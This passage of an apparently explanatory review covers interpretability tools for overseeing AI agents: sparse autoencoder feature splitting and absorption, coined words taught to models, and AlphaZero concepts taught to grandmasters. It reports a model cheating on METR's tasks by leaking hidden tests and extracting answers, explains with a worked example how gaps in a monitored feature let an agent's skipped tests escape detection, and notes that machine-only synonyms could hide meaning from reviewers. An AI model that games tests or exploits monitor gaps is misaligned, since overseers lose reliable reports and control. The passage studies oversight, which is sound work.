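The difference between results from embeddings and results from models' answers is harder to explain. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models can give human-like answers when a question names the relevant dimension, so Shani and colleagues' low correlations may understate how well language models can judge typicality. But Chi and colleagues asked about typicality directly and found limited agreement, though for events instead of objects. Asking the same models to rate Shani and colleagues' 1,049 items would separate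 the effect of the method from the effect of the subject.

The two studies of image models are easier to reconcile. Both found that ordinary training leaves the relations between broad categories poorly organised, and both improved those relations, Levels with simulated human judgements and Mehta and Bonner with eight broad labels. Only Levels tests narrow distinctions separately, so Mehta and Bonner's results give no reason to expect that eight broad labels would be enough for an overseer who needs to tell similar cases apart. Testing their networks on the narrow Levels triplets would show how much detail the networks lose when trained on broad labels.

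## Categories read from inside a model

Yang and colleagues trained networks on merged categories and found that a network can separate two kinds of case internally without having a label for the difference. An overseer who could read such distinctions would depend less on the model's reports. The usual tool for reading them is a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active *features* from a large dictionary.

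### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Let *x* be the list of numbers at one layer of a language model while it processes one token, which is a word or part of a word. The autoencoder gives each feature *i* a strength *a*ᵢ, which is zero for most features. It then produces a reconstruction, *x̂*, by adding up the active features' directions in proportion to their strengths. Training minimises

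Loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (sum over features *i* of *a*ᵢ)

The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and *λ* sets the balance between them. A common variant, Top-K, drops the second term and keeps only the *k* strongest features. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, with 60 to 120 features active at a time. Each dictionary had about 28 times as many features as the layer had numbers.

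People interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it. One feature in Jin and colleagues' examples responds to words such as "round" and "circular". In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a feature as the set of inputs that activate it, which lets them compare it with a human category case by case. These sets overlap, unlike the categories in a partition.

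The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder does not reward features for matching human categories. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that sparsity is only a proxy for interpretability, and that optimizing too strongly for it distorts the features in characteristic ways.

### Feature splitting

The researcher sets the granularity of the categories by choosing the size of the dictionary. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) wanted a short list of reasoning steps, so they sorted the sentences in models' reasoning with dictionaries of only 5 to 50 features. Their quality scores rose with the number of categories, but the gains levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories.

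A much larger dictionary tends to break broad categories up, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In Martin-Linares and Ling's example, a feature for punctuation marks gives way to separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, and no feature for punctuation in general remains. If *θ* is the set of tokens on which the broad feature fired, Zhang and colleagues write splitting as

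*θ* ≈ *θ*₁ ∪ *θ*₂ ∪ … ∪ *θ*ᵣ, with almost no overlap between the parts

The new features refine the old one, so an overseer who has found all of them can recover the broad category by checking whether any is active. Someone who stops after finding features for loosened tests and deleted tests will miss skipped tests. The narrow features can also mislead an overseer about the model, because the broad category may be the one that affects its behaviour.

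### Feature absorption

In *feature absorption*, a general feature remains but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on female names. If the dictionary also has a feature for "Lily", training may turn the general feature into one for female names except Lily.

Zhang and colleagues define absorption in terms of sets. Suppose a narrow category *C*₁ lies inside a broad category *C*₂, and *θ*₂ is the set of cases on which the feature for *C*₂ fires. Absorption occurs when

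P(a case is in *C*₁ but not in *θ*₂) > 0

In an invented example, an overseer monitors a feature that is meant to fire whenever an agent weakens a test. Of 100 weakened tests, 50 are loosened, 30 deleted and 20 skipped. The feature fires on all the loosened and deleted tests, but a narrower feature fires in its place on the skipped ones, so the overseer misses 20% of the weakened tests. If those misses were random, an agent that skipped ten tests would escape detection entirely about once in ten million attempts. Because the feature misses every skipped test, the agent escapes detection every time. Testing the feature on loosened and deleted tests would not reveal the gap. If developers penalised the agent whenever the feature fired, skipping tests would be the only kind of weakening that went unpunished.

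The overseer could close the gap by watching the narrower feature as well, but only if they knew about it.

Jin and colleagues show why training favours absorption. Suppose the activation on a skipped test has a strength of 3 in the direction for weakened tests and 4 in a perpendicular direction specific to skipping. Two separate features add 3 + 4 = 7 to the activity penalty. A single feature pointing in the combined direction gives the same reconstruction but adds only √(3² + 4²) = 5. Under Top-K, the single feature takes up one of the *k* places instead of two. With either method, the general feature for weakened tests can stay at zero on skipped tests without making the reconstruction worse.

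### Measuring absorption

The standard test for absorption comes from Chanin and colleagues (2024), who sorted words by first letter, a category with a clear answer for every word. Jin and colleagues describe the test as measuring how often the general features for a letter fail to fire when a feature for a specific word is active. For instance, a feature for words that start with S might not fire on "short" or "small". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in hundreds of autoencoders.

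Measured absorption rates vary widely. Using standard dictionaries with about 100 active features per token, Jin and colleagues found rates of 19% on Gemma-2-2B, 15% on Llama-3-8B and less than 1% on Qwen3-8B. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) report 51% on Gemma-2-2B, for the next layer up and a smaller dictionary with about 50 active features. An overseer therefore can't assume that a rate measured for one dictionary at one layer holds for another. The low figure for Qwen3-8B could mean that absorption is rare there, or that first letters are a poor test of that layer.

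Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at which features fire in place of the expected one, using 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B. In one with about 4,000 features, the feature closest to "begins with s" did not fire on 682 tokens that begin with s. A feature for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding".

They report that 99.99% of the features that took over cases in this way neither contained the general feature nor lay inside it. That result is nearly guaranteed, since a feature that fires where the general one doesn't can't lie inside it. About half of the tokens on which these features fired did not begin with the letter, which is more informative. The absorbing feature often cuts across the general category instead of being a narrower part of it, so an overseer who adds it to the watch list will catch the missing cases but also get false alarms.

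The absorption rate correlated strongly with the number of misses that another feature picked up (0.95) but only weakly with the total number of misses (0.15). The set definition, which counts every miss inside the narrow category, is therefore broader than what the test measures. In the Top-K dictionaries, the general feature usually had a positive score on the missed tokens, but *k* other features scored higher. An overseer might recover some of these cases by reading the scores before the autoencoder discards the lower ones.

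Allowing more features to be active also reduces absorption. As the limit rose, the chance that the general feature fired along with the narrow one increased from 41% to 91% and then 99%. But at the highest limit, features began to cover several unrelated things.

### No canonical set of units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) concluded that no single dictionary gives a definitive list of a model's concepts, as would follow if the categories depend on dictionary size and the number of active features. Martin-Linares and Ling summarise the evidence as showing that many features that a larger dictionary adds are only more selective versions of existing ones. Researchers can also often approximate one feature as a mixture of a few more basic ones. For example, "red triangle" might break down into "red" and "triangle".

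Chance affects the result too. Venhoff and colleagues cite earlier research in which only about 30% of a large dictionary's features reappeared when researchers retrained it from a different random start. With their own dictionary of 15 features, an average of 93.3% of the features in one training run had a close match in another, across five runs. Broad categories may therefore be easier to reproduce than narrow ones, although the small dictionary also differed in other ways, such as describing whole sentences instead of tokens.

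Martin-Linares and Ling looked for a stable core of features by training a dictionary seven times, each time keeping the features that contributed most to the model's predictions and retraining the rest from scratch. The final core was the 197 features that survived the last two selections. Because the chosen features' input directions were carried over from one round to the next, their survival shows that they remained useful, but not that training would rediscover them independently.

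An overseer doesn't need a canonical list of features, since they can test any dictionary for the distinctions their decision needs. But a model may still represent a distinction even if one dictionary has no feature for it.

### Dictionaries with a hierarchy

One way researchers have tried to keep broad features intact is to use a nested, or *Matryoshka*, dictionary, which contains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. In training, the first group of features must reconstruct the activations alone, then the first and second groups must do so together, and so on. The early features have to cover skipped tests without help from narrower ones, which discourages gaps in their coverage.

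Cao and colleagues' tree-structured dictionary assigns narrow features to a broader parent and lets them fire only when that parent fires. They argue that this firing pattern does not by itself establish a hierarchy. One of their features fired mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", so a feature for political words looked like its child when judged by firing alone. Training therefore also requires the broad features to produce a reasonable reconstruction before the narrow ones refine it, so that parent and child tend to share a meaning.

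Shen and colleagues use a graph, in which a feature can have several parents or none. One of their features fires on references to appellants in lawsuits. Its three parents fire on language about appeals, forms of the word "appeal", and terms for parties to a case. When all three were active, the child was active 98.7% of the time, but no single parent predicted it more than 38.4% of the time. Of the 30,720 features in their dictionary, 65% had no parents or children. Of the features with parents, 24% had more than one, so they would not fit in a tree.

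Jin and colleagues keep the dictionary's structure unchanged and add a *consistency penalty*. For each feature in a pair that points in similar directions, they square its strengths over a batch of tokens, add them up and take the square root, then add the two results. Suppose that in a batch of 100 tokens, the general feature has a strength of 3 on every token and the specific feature has a strength of 4 on ten of them. The results are 30 for the general feature and about 12.6 for the specific one, which add up to about 42.6.

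| | Separate features | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Usual activity penalty | 100 × 3 + 10 × 4 = 340 | 90 × 3 + 10 × 5 = 320 |
| Consistency penalty | √(100 × 9) + √(10 × 16) = 42.6 | √(90 × 9) + √(10 × 25) = 44.3 |

Unlike the usual penalty, which favours absorption, the new one favours separate features. Jin and colleagues multiply the new penalty by the square of the directions' similarity so that it doesn't push unrelated features together. Without this factor, their reconstruction score fell from 0.963 to 0.844.

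Their proof that the penalty reduces absorption depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs they checked. Ignoring the safeguard, their formula also implies that the penalty is lowest when a little absorption remains. For a pair with the median values they measured, the general feature would fire at about 90% of its full strength on the narrow cases. This would matter little to an overseer who only checks whether the feature is active.

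### Gains and costs

In five training runs on Gemma-2-2B, the consistency penalty reduced absorption from 19.1% to 6.6%, and a nested dictionary reduced it to 3.6%. Jin and colleagues prefer their penalty because the nested dictionary reconstructs the model's behaviour less well, but the difference is small. Reconstruction scores were 0.9621 for the standard dictionary, 0.9628 with the penalty and 0.9597 for the nested dictionary. In a single run on a later layer, the nested dictionary scored higher than the standard one.

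The evidence on splitting is weaker. The standard dictionary needed an average of 1.10 features per letter and the one with the penalty needed 1.04, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. First letters may not split much.

Shen and colleagues compared several structures on the same model and data. They also checked whether the parent-child relations held on new text, whether the child added anything to its parents, and whether a language model that was not told the method judged the relation meaningful.

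| Dictionary | Absorption | Variance explained | Relations that passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with relations inferred afterwards | 51.4% | 66.8% | 40.6% |
| Nested, with relations inferred afterwards | 12.7% | 68.0% | 25.4% |
| Tree (Cao and colleagues' design) | 5.1% | 66.3% | 18.8% |
| Tree (an earlier design, HSAE) | 10.2% | 66.5% | 51.1% |
| Graph | 9.2% | 67.0% | 69.6% |

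Cao and colleagues' tree has the least absorption and the least reliable relations. The comparison is not quite even, because the tree had about 41 active features per token, compared with about 50 for the others. Its low absorption is also partly a result of its design, in which a parent feature is always active when its child is, whether or not the two are related in meaning.

Cao and colleagues' own tests were more favourable to the tree, which found far more coherent pairs than nested and standard dictionaries did. They mostly used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and they checked pairs differently, by testing whether parent and child both pointed towards the child's concept. Each team found that its own design produced the best hierarchy by its own criteria, and an independent comparison would be more convincing than either team's results. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their tree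 leaves more features permanently inactive than other designs do and still contains some unrelated pairs. Even in the graph, three in ten relations failed at least one check.

A better structure of features would not necessarily match the human hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues took 58,104 pairs of nested letter categories, such as words beginning with "st" and words beginning with "s", and found the feature that best represented each category. The narrower category's feature lay inside the broader one's in only 0.8% of pairs. In 39%, the same feature represented both. Words beginning with "tw" ended up under "w" instead of "t". Features for days of the week often lay outside the feature for time.

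### Naming what a dictionary finds

People can't label tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers usually ask a language model to do it. In Jin and colleagues' version, one model reads 15 passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Another model uses the description to predict which of 15 new passages will activate the feature. The predictions were correct about 93% of the time for most kinds of dictionary.

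A name can pass such a test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the feature closest to "begins with b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so "has a b near the start" would be more accurate. A rule describing that feature scored 0.93 on tokens held back for testing, but its *F1* on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. F1 falls when a rule picks wrong cases or misses right ones.

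Such a drop can easily occur when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and its name fits all 100 but also 1% of the rest. In a test with 100 tokens of each kind, the name gives about one wrong prediction in 200. Across the whole vocabulary, the name fits 199 tokens, and nearly half of them (99) don't activate the feature, though an overseer would expect them to. *Concept leakage* is a related risk, in which a feature carries information that its name doesn't cover.

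People can check every category name when the dictionary is small. Venhoff and colleagues gave a language model 200 sentences from each cluster, half of them the strongest examples, and asked it what function the sentences served in the reasoning. For one model with 15 clusters, 14 of the resulting categories matched a label a person had written.

The question encourages answers that name a step in the reasoning, where someone else might name the topic. For example, "algebra" and "checking an answer" both accurately describe the invented sentence "Substituting 3 back into the equation gives 12, as required". But neither category contains the other, because models also check answers outside algebra and most algebra isn't checking. An overseer who wants to know whether a model checked its work needs the second label, and a loose standard for whether two labels match could hide the difference.

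### Finding concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Results from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for these tools, support the point about known concepts. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, when labelled examples are available, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations often do as well as sparse autoencoder features or better. An overseer who already has the concept "weakened test" can label some edits and train such a classifier, rather than depend on a sparse autoencoder having learned the right feature.

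Combining features can help, but it brings back the need for labels. Zhang and colleagues raised the F1 score for pictures of tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768 by requiring five features to fire together. They needed labelled pictures to choose the five, and someone with those pictures could train a classifier instead.

Shen and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. They removed the leading feature for each of the 26 first letters and measured how far the model's score for the target fell. The average drop was 3.91 with their graph dictionary and 3.23 with a standard one, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Better dictionaries can therefore give people better control over a known concept. But the comparison leaves out directions learned from labelled examples, the alternative in Peng and colleagues' argument.

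As the argument recommends, Venhoff and colleagues used a small dictionary to discover types of reasoning step, then trained separate directions to produce those steps, because the features that best summarise a model's activity need not be the ones that change its behaviour. They added these directions to *base models*, which had not had the extra training in reasoning, at moments chosen with the help of the trained model. When the trained model had learned through reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the performance gap between it and the base model. When it had learned from another model's worked solutions, this recovered about 11%, even though the categories had scored about equally well. An overseer may therefore be unable to steer a model with a category even when the category's name is clear and well tested.

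Discovery is harder to score because there are no known correct answers to check against. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which two features fired together and found that a simple rule described 31% of these overlaps well. For example, a feature for forms of the word "add" overlapped with one for verbs used in sorting, giving a category that contained "add", "insert" and "delete". People have no everyday word for that category, so they might have to coin one. Other overlaps had no apparent meaning.

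A classifier trained on labelled edits may miss skipped tests if none of those edits skips one, as may a translation rule learned from such labels. A dictionary trained on unlabelled activations might still contain a feature for skipped tests, and someone who noticed it could label some examples and retrain the classifier. But with 65,536 features, a language model would have to review most of them, and a feature it named "test configuration" would be easy to overlook.

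## New words for concepts that only one side has

People have no everyday word for the overlap between features that contained "add", "insert" and "delete", a category that a model appears to use. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should fill such gaps with *neologisms*, or newly coined words. They start from the premise that people and machines have partly different concepts. People would use some of the new words to teach machines human concepts and others to name machan concepts.

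A useful word is neither too exact nor too general. A word for the arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to nearly everything and so conveys very little. For someone reviewing test edits, a word for raising one test's permitted error from 1% to 2% would be too narrow to reuse, and "updated" is too broad.

Hewitt and colleagues also hope that new names will stop people from assuming that a machine's concept matches their own. In 2017, OpenAI described a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". A coined name would have reminded readers that the unit might differ from the human idea of sentiment, although they still wouldn't have known how.

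### Objections to the proposal

Larger models might close the gap without any new words, as models have already progressed from barely coherent paragraphs to poetry and code, but this is far from assured. Larger models did not reliably match people better in Studdiford and colleagues' comparison or in Chlapanis and colleagues' free-response experiments. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people still can't explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response. They also expect superhuman systems to widen the gap. But superhuman performance wouldn't necessarily widen it, because a system can outperform people through sheer calculation, without any new concepts.

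Another objection is that existing words are enough, because people can describe a new idea in a sentence or a paragraph. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description may exist for any concept, but argue that long descriptions are unwieldy. Without the word "house", speakers would have to repeat its definition every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This concession weakens the claim in the paper's title, because it implies that new words make AI easier to understand but might not be necessary.

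Other researchers would prefer an exact description of the mechanism inside the model. Hewitt and colleagues answer that nobody knows which level of detail is right, since a network can be described in terms of layers, circuits, single units, code or atoms. They add that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the worm. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a complete map would be enough, but it is less effective against research on mechanisms in general, much of which already looks for units of intermediate size, such as the features found by sparse autoencoders.

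### Adding a word to a model

Hewitt and colleagues propose a simple way to teach a language model a new word:

1. Add the word to the model's vocabulary and give it an embedding, copied at first from an existing word.
2. Write prompts that contain the new word, and pair each with a chosen response that fits its intended meaning and a rejected response that doesn't.
3. Adjust the new embedding until the model favours the chosen responses. Leave every other number in the model unchanged.
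4. Use the word in ordinary prompts. When a prompt doesn't contain it, the model behaves exactly as before.

For a response *y*, let *r*(*y*) be the logarithm of how many times more probable the response has become since training began. As the paper describes it, training minimises

Loss = −log *σ*(*β* × [*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)]) − log *σ*(*β* × *r*(chosen))

Here *σ* (sigma) is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant. The first term rewards a growing preference for the chosen response. It would improve even if the chosen response became half as probable, as long as the rejected one became a quarter as probable. In early experiments, both kinds of response became less probable and the model's text deteriorated, so the researchers added the second term.

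The paper tests the method on Gemma 2B, a small open model that is now old. To teach Gemma to control length, the researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for answers of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words. With the ordinary word, Gemma's answers to the test questions never fell within either range. With the new word, many more did, though the paper shows this only in charts. In one example, Gemma's ordinary tiramisu recipe was 344 words too short. Its recipe with the new word was long enough, partly because it included advice about powdered sugar, which wasn't an ingredient.

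The researchers trained a second word to request varied answers, using successive answers from a stronger model in which each chosen response differed from the one before it. They tested the word by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Ten random guesses find the right number 69% of the time. Ordinary Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find the right number only about 20% of the time. The new word made the guesses much more varied, but this very simple test doesn't show that the word would produce poems or plans that people consider different.

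Only one experiment used a new word to convey a concept from machine to human. Gemma scored its own answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the word on the answers it scored highest. When Gemma was asked for answers that "extremely" fit the word, they scored 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when it was asked for the opposite. In one of the opposite answers, Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds, which is consistent with the low scores it often gave to refusals. A person could learn something about Gemma's standards this way, but could also learn it by reading the scored answers.

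### Asking a model what its new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, repeated the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a newer model, with seven simple concepts. They trained each word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 other questions. Their measure was the share of the gap that a word closed between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples:

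Share closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

They then asked Gemma what each word meant. Gemma listed synonyms and answered a 12-part questionnaire, and another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into a single instruction. To test these definitions, the researchers put them in the prompt in place of the new word and measured the same share. They call this *plug-in evaluation*.

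| Concept | New word | Instruction from questionnaire | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well, but so did the instructions, which used only existing words. The researchers had first defined all seven concepts in plain English, for example by telling a strong model to "be as concise as possible". They also tried five more complex concepts, such as references to islands and other places. On these, the new words scored 1.54 to 1.91 out of 2, and plain descriptions scored 1.72 to 1.92. These experiments show that a new word can convey a concept, but they don't show that any of these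 concepts needed a new word.

A better test used a concept that people can't easily apply themselves: answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used a new word for the concept, and 28% of the time when it gave five examples instead. But when the researchers used their new word for "short", 72% of the answers also met the Gemini standard, so much of the first word's success may have come from making answers shorter. When they asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, the answers were rarely short, and only 24% were probable.

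Overseers often can't add an embedding to a closed model, but they can define a word by giving examples in the prompt. Ten examples closed an average of 46% of the gap for Gemma on five of the simple concepts, and 96% for the more capable Gemini-2.5-Flash. The advantage of training an embedding may therefore shrink as models improve.

### Machine-only synonyms

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word that had been trained to produce single-sentence answers. Gemma's reply gave the word a made-up origin, as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and included "lack" in the list of synonyms. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. The same request reduced the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had no access to the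 trained word, from 37 sentences to 4.

"Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization" calls "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that seems unrelated to the new word in people's eyes but has a similar effect on models. The researchers judged for themselves that people would miss the connection, as they didn't ask anyone what a "lack answer" might be. Both models tested come from Google, so other companies' models may not respond the same way.

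An overseer can't tell whether a model's definition is right just by reading it. "Detailed" is a sensible synonym for the new word that produced long answers, yet asking Gemma for a detailed answer made its answers 6% shorter. The word "lack" had the intended effect even though the model gave a false etymology for it.

Plug-in evaluation catches definitions that have no effect, but a definition can pass and still describe the wrong category. For wrong answers, the instruction was to reply with a random word or a string of characters. It scored 127% because gibberish is even more wrong than the training examples, which were produced by requesting factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers. Someone who trusted that definition would watch for gibberish and could miss a fluent answer that makes a false claim. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, Gemma said its tone under the same word was friendly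 and helpful.

Some definitions probably describe the word that training started from. The researchers initialized four of the embeddings, including the one for frequent use of "like", as copies of the embedding for "single". Gemma's synonyms for the new "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", and none closed more than 5% of the gap. Training the same concept from several starting words, and keeping only the parts of the definition that recur, would help remove traces of the starting word.

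Machine-only synonyms also make it riskier to rely on reading AI systems' messages to one another. A reviewer could see an ordinary word in a message between two coding agents and not realise that it changes what the agent receiving it does.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People may be able to learn a machine's concept before anyone has named it. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts could be read from its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

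They represented a concept as a direction *v* in one layer of the network. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations and picks the best. The researchers compared the chosen continuation with worse ones and looked for a direction that separated them. If *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the network's activations at step *t* of the better and worse continuations, they solved

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

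‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. *v* = 0 also satisfies the conditions as printed, so a working version needs another rule to exclude it. The researchers used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They reasoned that these positions involve complex ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

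Two filters removed most of the candidates:

- *Teachability.* The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than a version trained on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the main patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1%.

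Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both filters. The novelty filter shows that a pattern is less prominent in AlphaZero's internal representations of a sample of human games. It can't establish that no player has ever had the idea.

Four grandmasters, all of whom have held world championship titles, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

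| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One concept shows how narrow these distinctions can be. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened the opponent's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before study and two afterwards.

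Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 rises in 10 changes would happen about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report a stronger result, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual calculation can't give less than about 0.3 with this pattern of rises and falls.

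Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who saw unrelated positions or simply practised, although they made such a comparison for earlier versions of AlphaZero. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for surprising moves in general, but note that players at this level do so anyway. Four people are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept. Chess also has clear rules and results, so anyone can check a move with a strong program, but an overseer who learns a new category for an agent's behaviour will rarely have an independent check.

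A person can learn a machine's concept and still disagree about when it matters. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another. They may have recognised the idea without trusting it. One player who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle later rejected a similar plan because the opponent could try to keep an extra pawn, whereas AlphaZero gave more weight to space than to material.

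### The cost of learning a word, and how to test it

Learning new categories is much harder for people than for machines. Gemma learned each simple concept from 2,100 examples that another model had written. The grandmasters, among the best players in the world, worked through four difficult examples of each concept and still missed AlphaZero's move in more than half of the new puzzles. When either side could learn the other's category, teaching the machine will usually be easier. Overseers can then focus on learning the machine concepts that would change decisions they make often.

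Hewitt and colleagues measured the answers that a word produced, and Schut and colleagues counted matching moves. Neither measure directly tests whether both sides apply a concept to the same cases. A player can find the right move for a different reason, and a model that flatters on request may not recognise flattery in someone else's answer.

A direct test of whether both sides understand a new word the same way is to have them label new cases independently. Suppose reviewers coin "hollow" for an edit that leaves a test running but unable to fail. They teach the word to a coding agent, then they and the agent each label 200 new edits. Each side calls 20 edits hollow, and 14 of these are the same. The two sides agree on 94% of the edits, but mostly on ones that neither calls hollow. Of the 26 edits that at least one side calls hollow, they agree on only 14, or 54%. The reviewers should then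 look at the other 12 to see where the two meanings differ.

The word should also keep its meaning in new sentences. Hewitt and colleagues found that words trained with only one phrasing closed an average of 101% of the gap with that phrasing, but 75% across varied phrasings and 52% when a prompt combined two new words. Training with 16 phrasings, some of them negative, raised the average across varied phrasings to 96% and the average for combined words to 76%.

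A final limitation is that in both neologism papers, the researchers prevented the model from writing the new words. A reviewer could use a word taught this way to tell an agent not to leave hollow tests, or to ask whether a particular test is hollow, but the agent could not use the word in its own summary.

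## Distinctions needed to judge what an AI agent did

A new word such as "hollow" is worth teaching when it changes how we judge what an agent did. The estimate of one recent model's ability changed by a factor of more than twenty depending on how a single category, cheating, was treated.

### Whether cheating counts as success

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR's measure is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take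 people between a few minutes and a day.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR counted a run as cheating if the model raised its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task ruled out. In one run, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

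An invented example shows how one category can have such a large effect. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each length.

| Task length | Solved | Failed | Cheated | Success rate if cheating is failure | If discarded | If success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 88% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10% | 33% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to 50% somewhere between 1-hour and 4-hour tasks. If the tester discards the runs with cheating, the rate falls to 50% between 4-hour and 16-hour tasks, but only three results remain at 16 hours, which makes the estimate very uncertain. If cheating counts as success, the rate is still 80% on the longest tasks, so the tester has to guess where it would reach 50%.

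METR faced the same difficulties. Without the cheating runs, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. An estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. It did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, including the one from its usual rule.

Counting runs with cheating as failures understates a model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs overstates its ability if it cheats mainly on tasks that it can't otherwise do. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer to a long task as equivalent to doing the work. All three rules depend on detection, because a run with undetected cheating counts as an honest success. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

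The choice of rule also affects comparisons between models. Transformer notes that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would appear to be far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI, so this evidence was not entirely independent.

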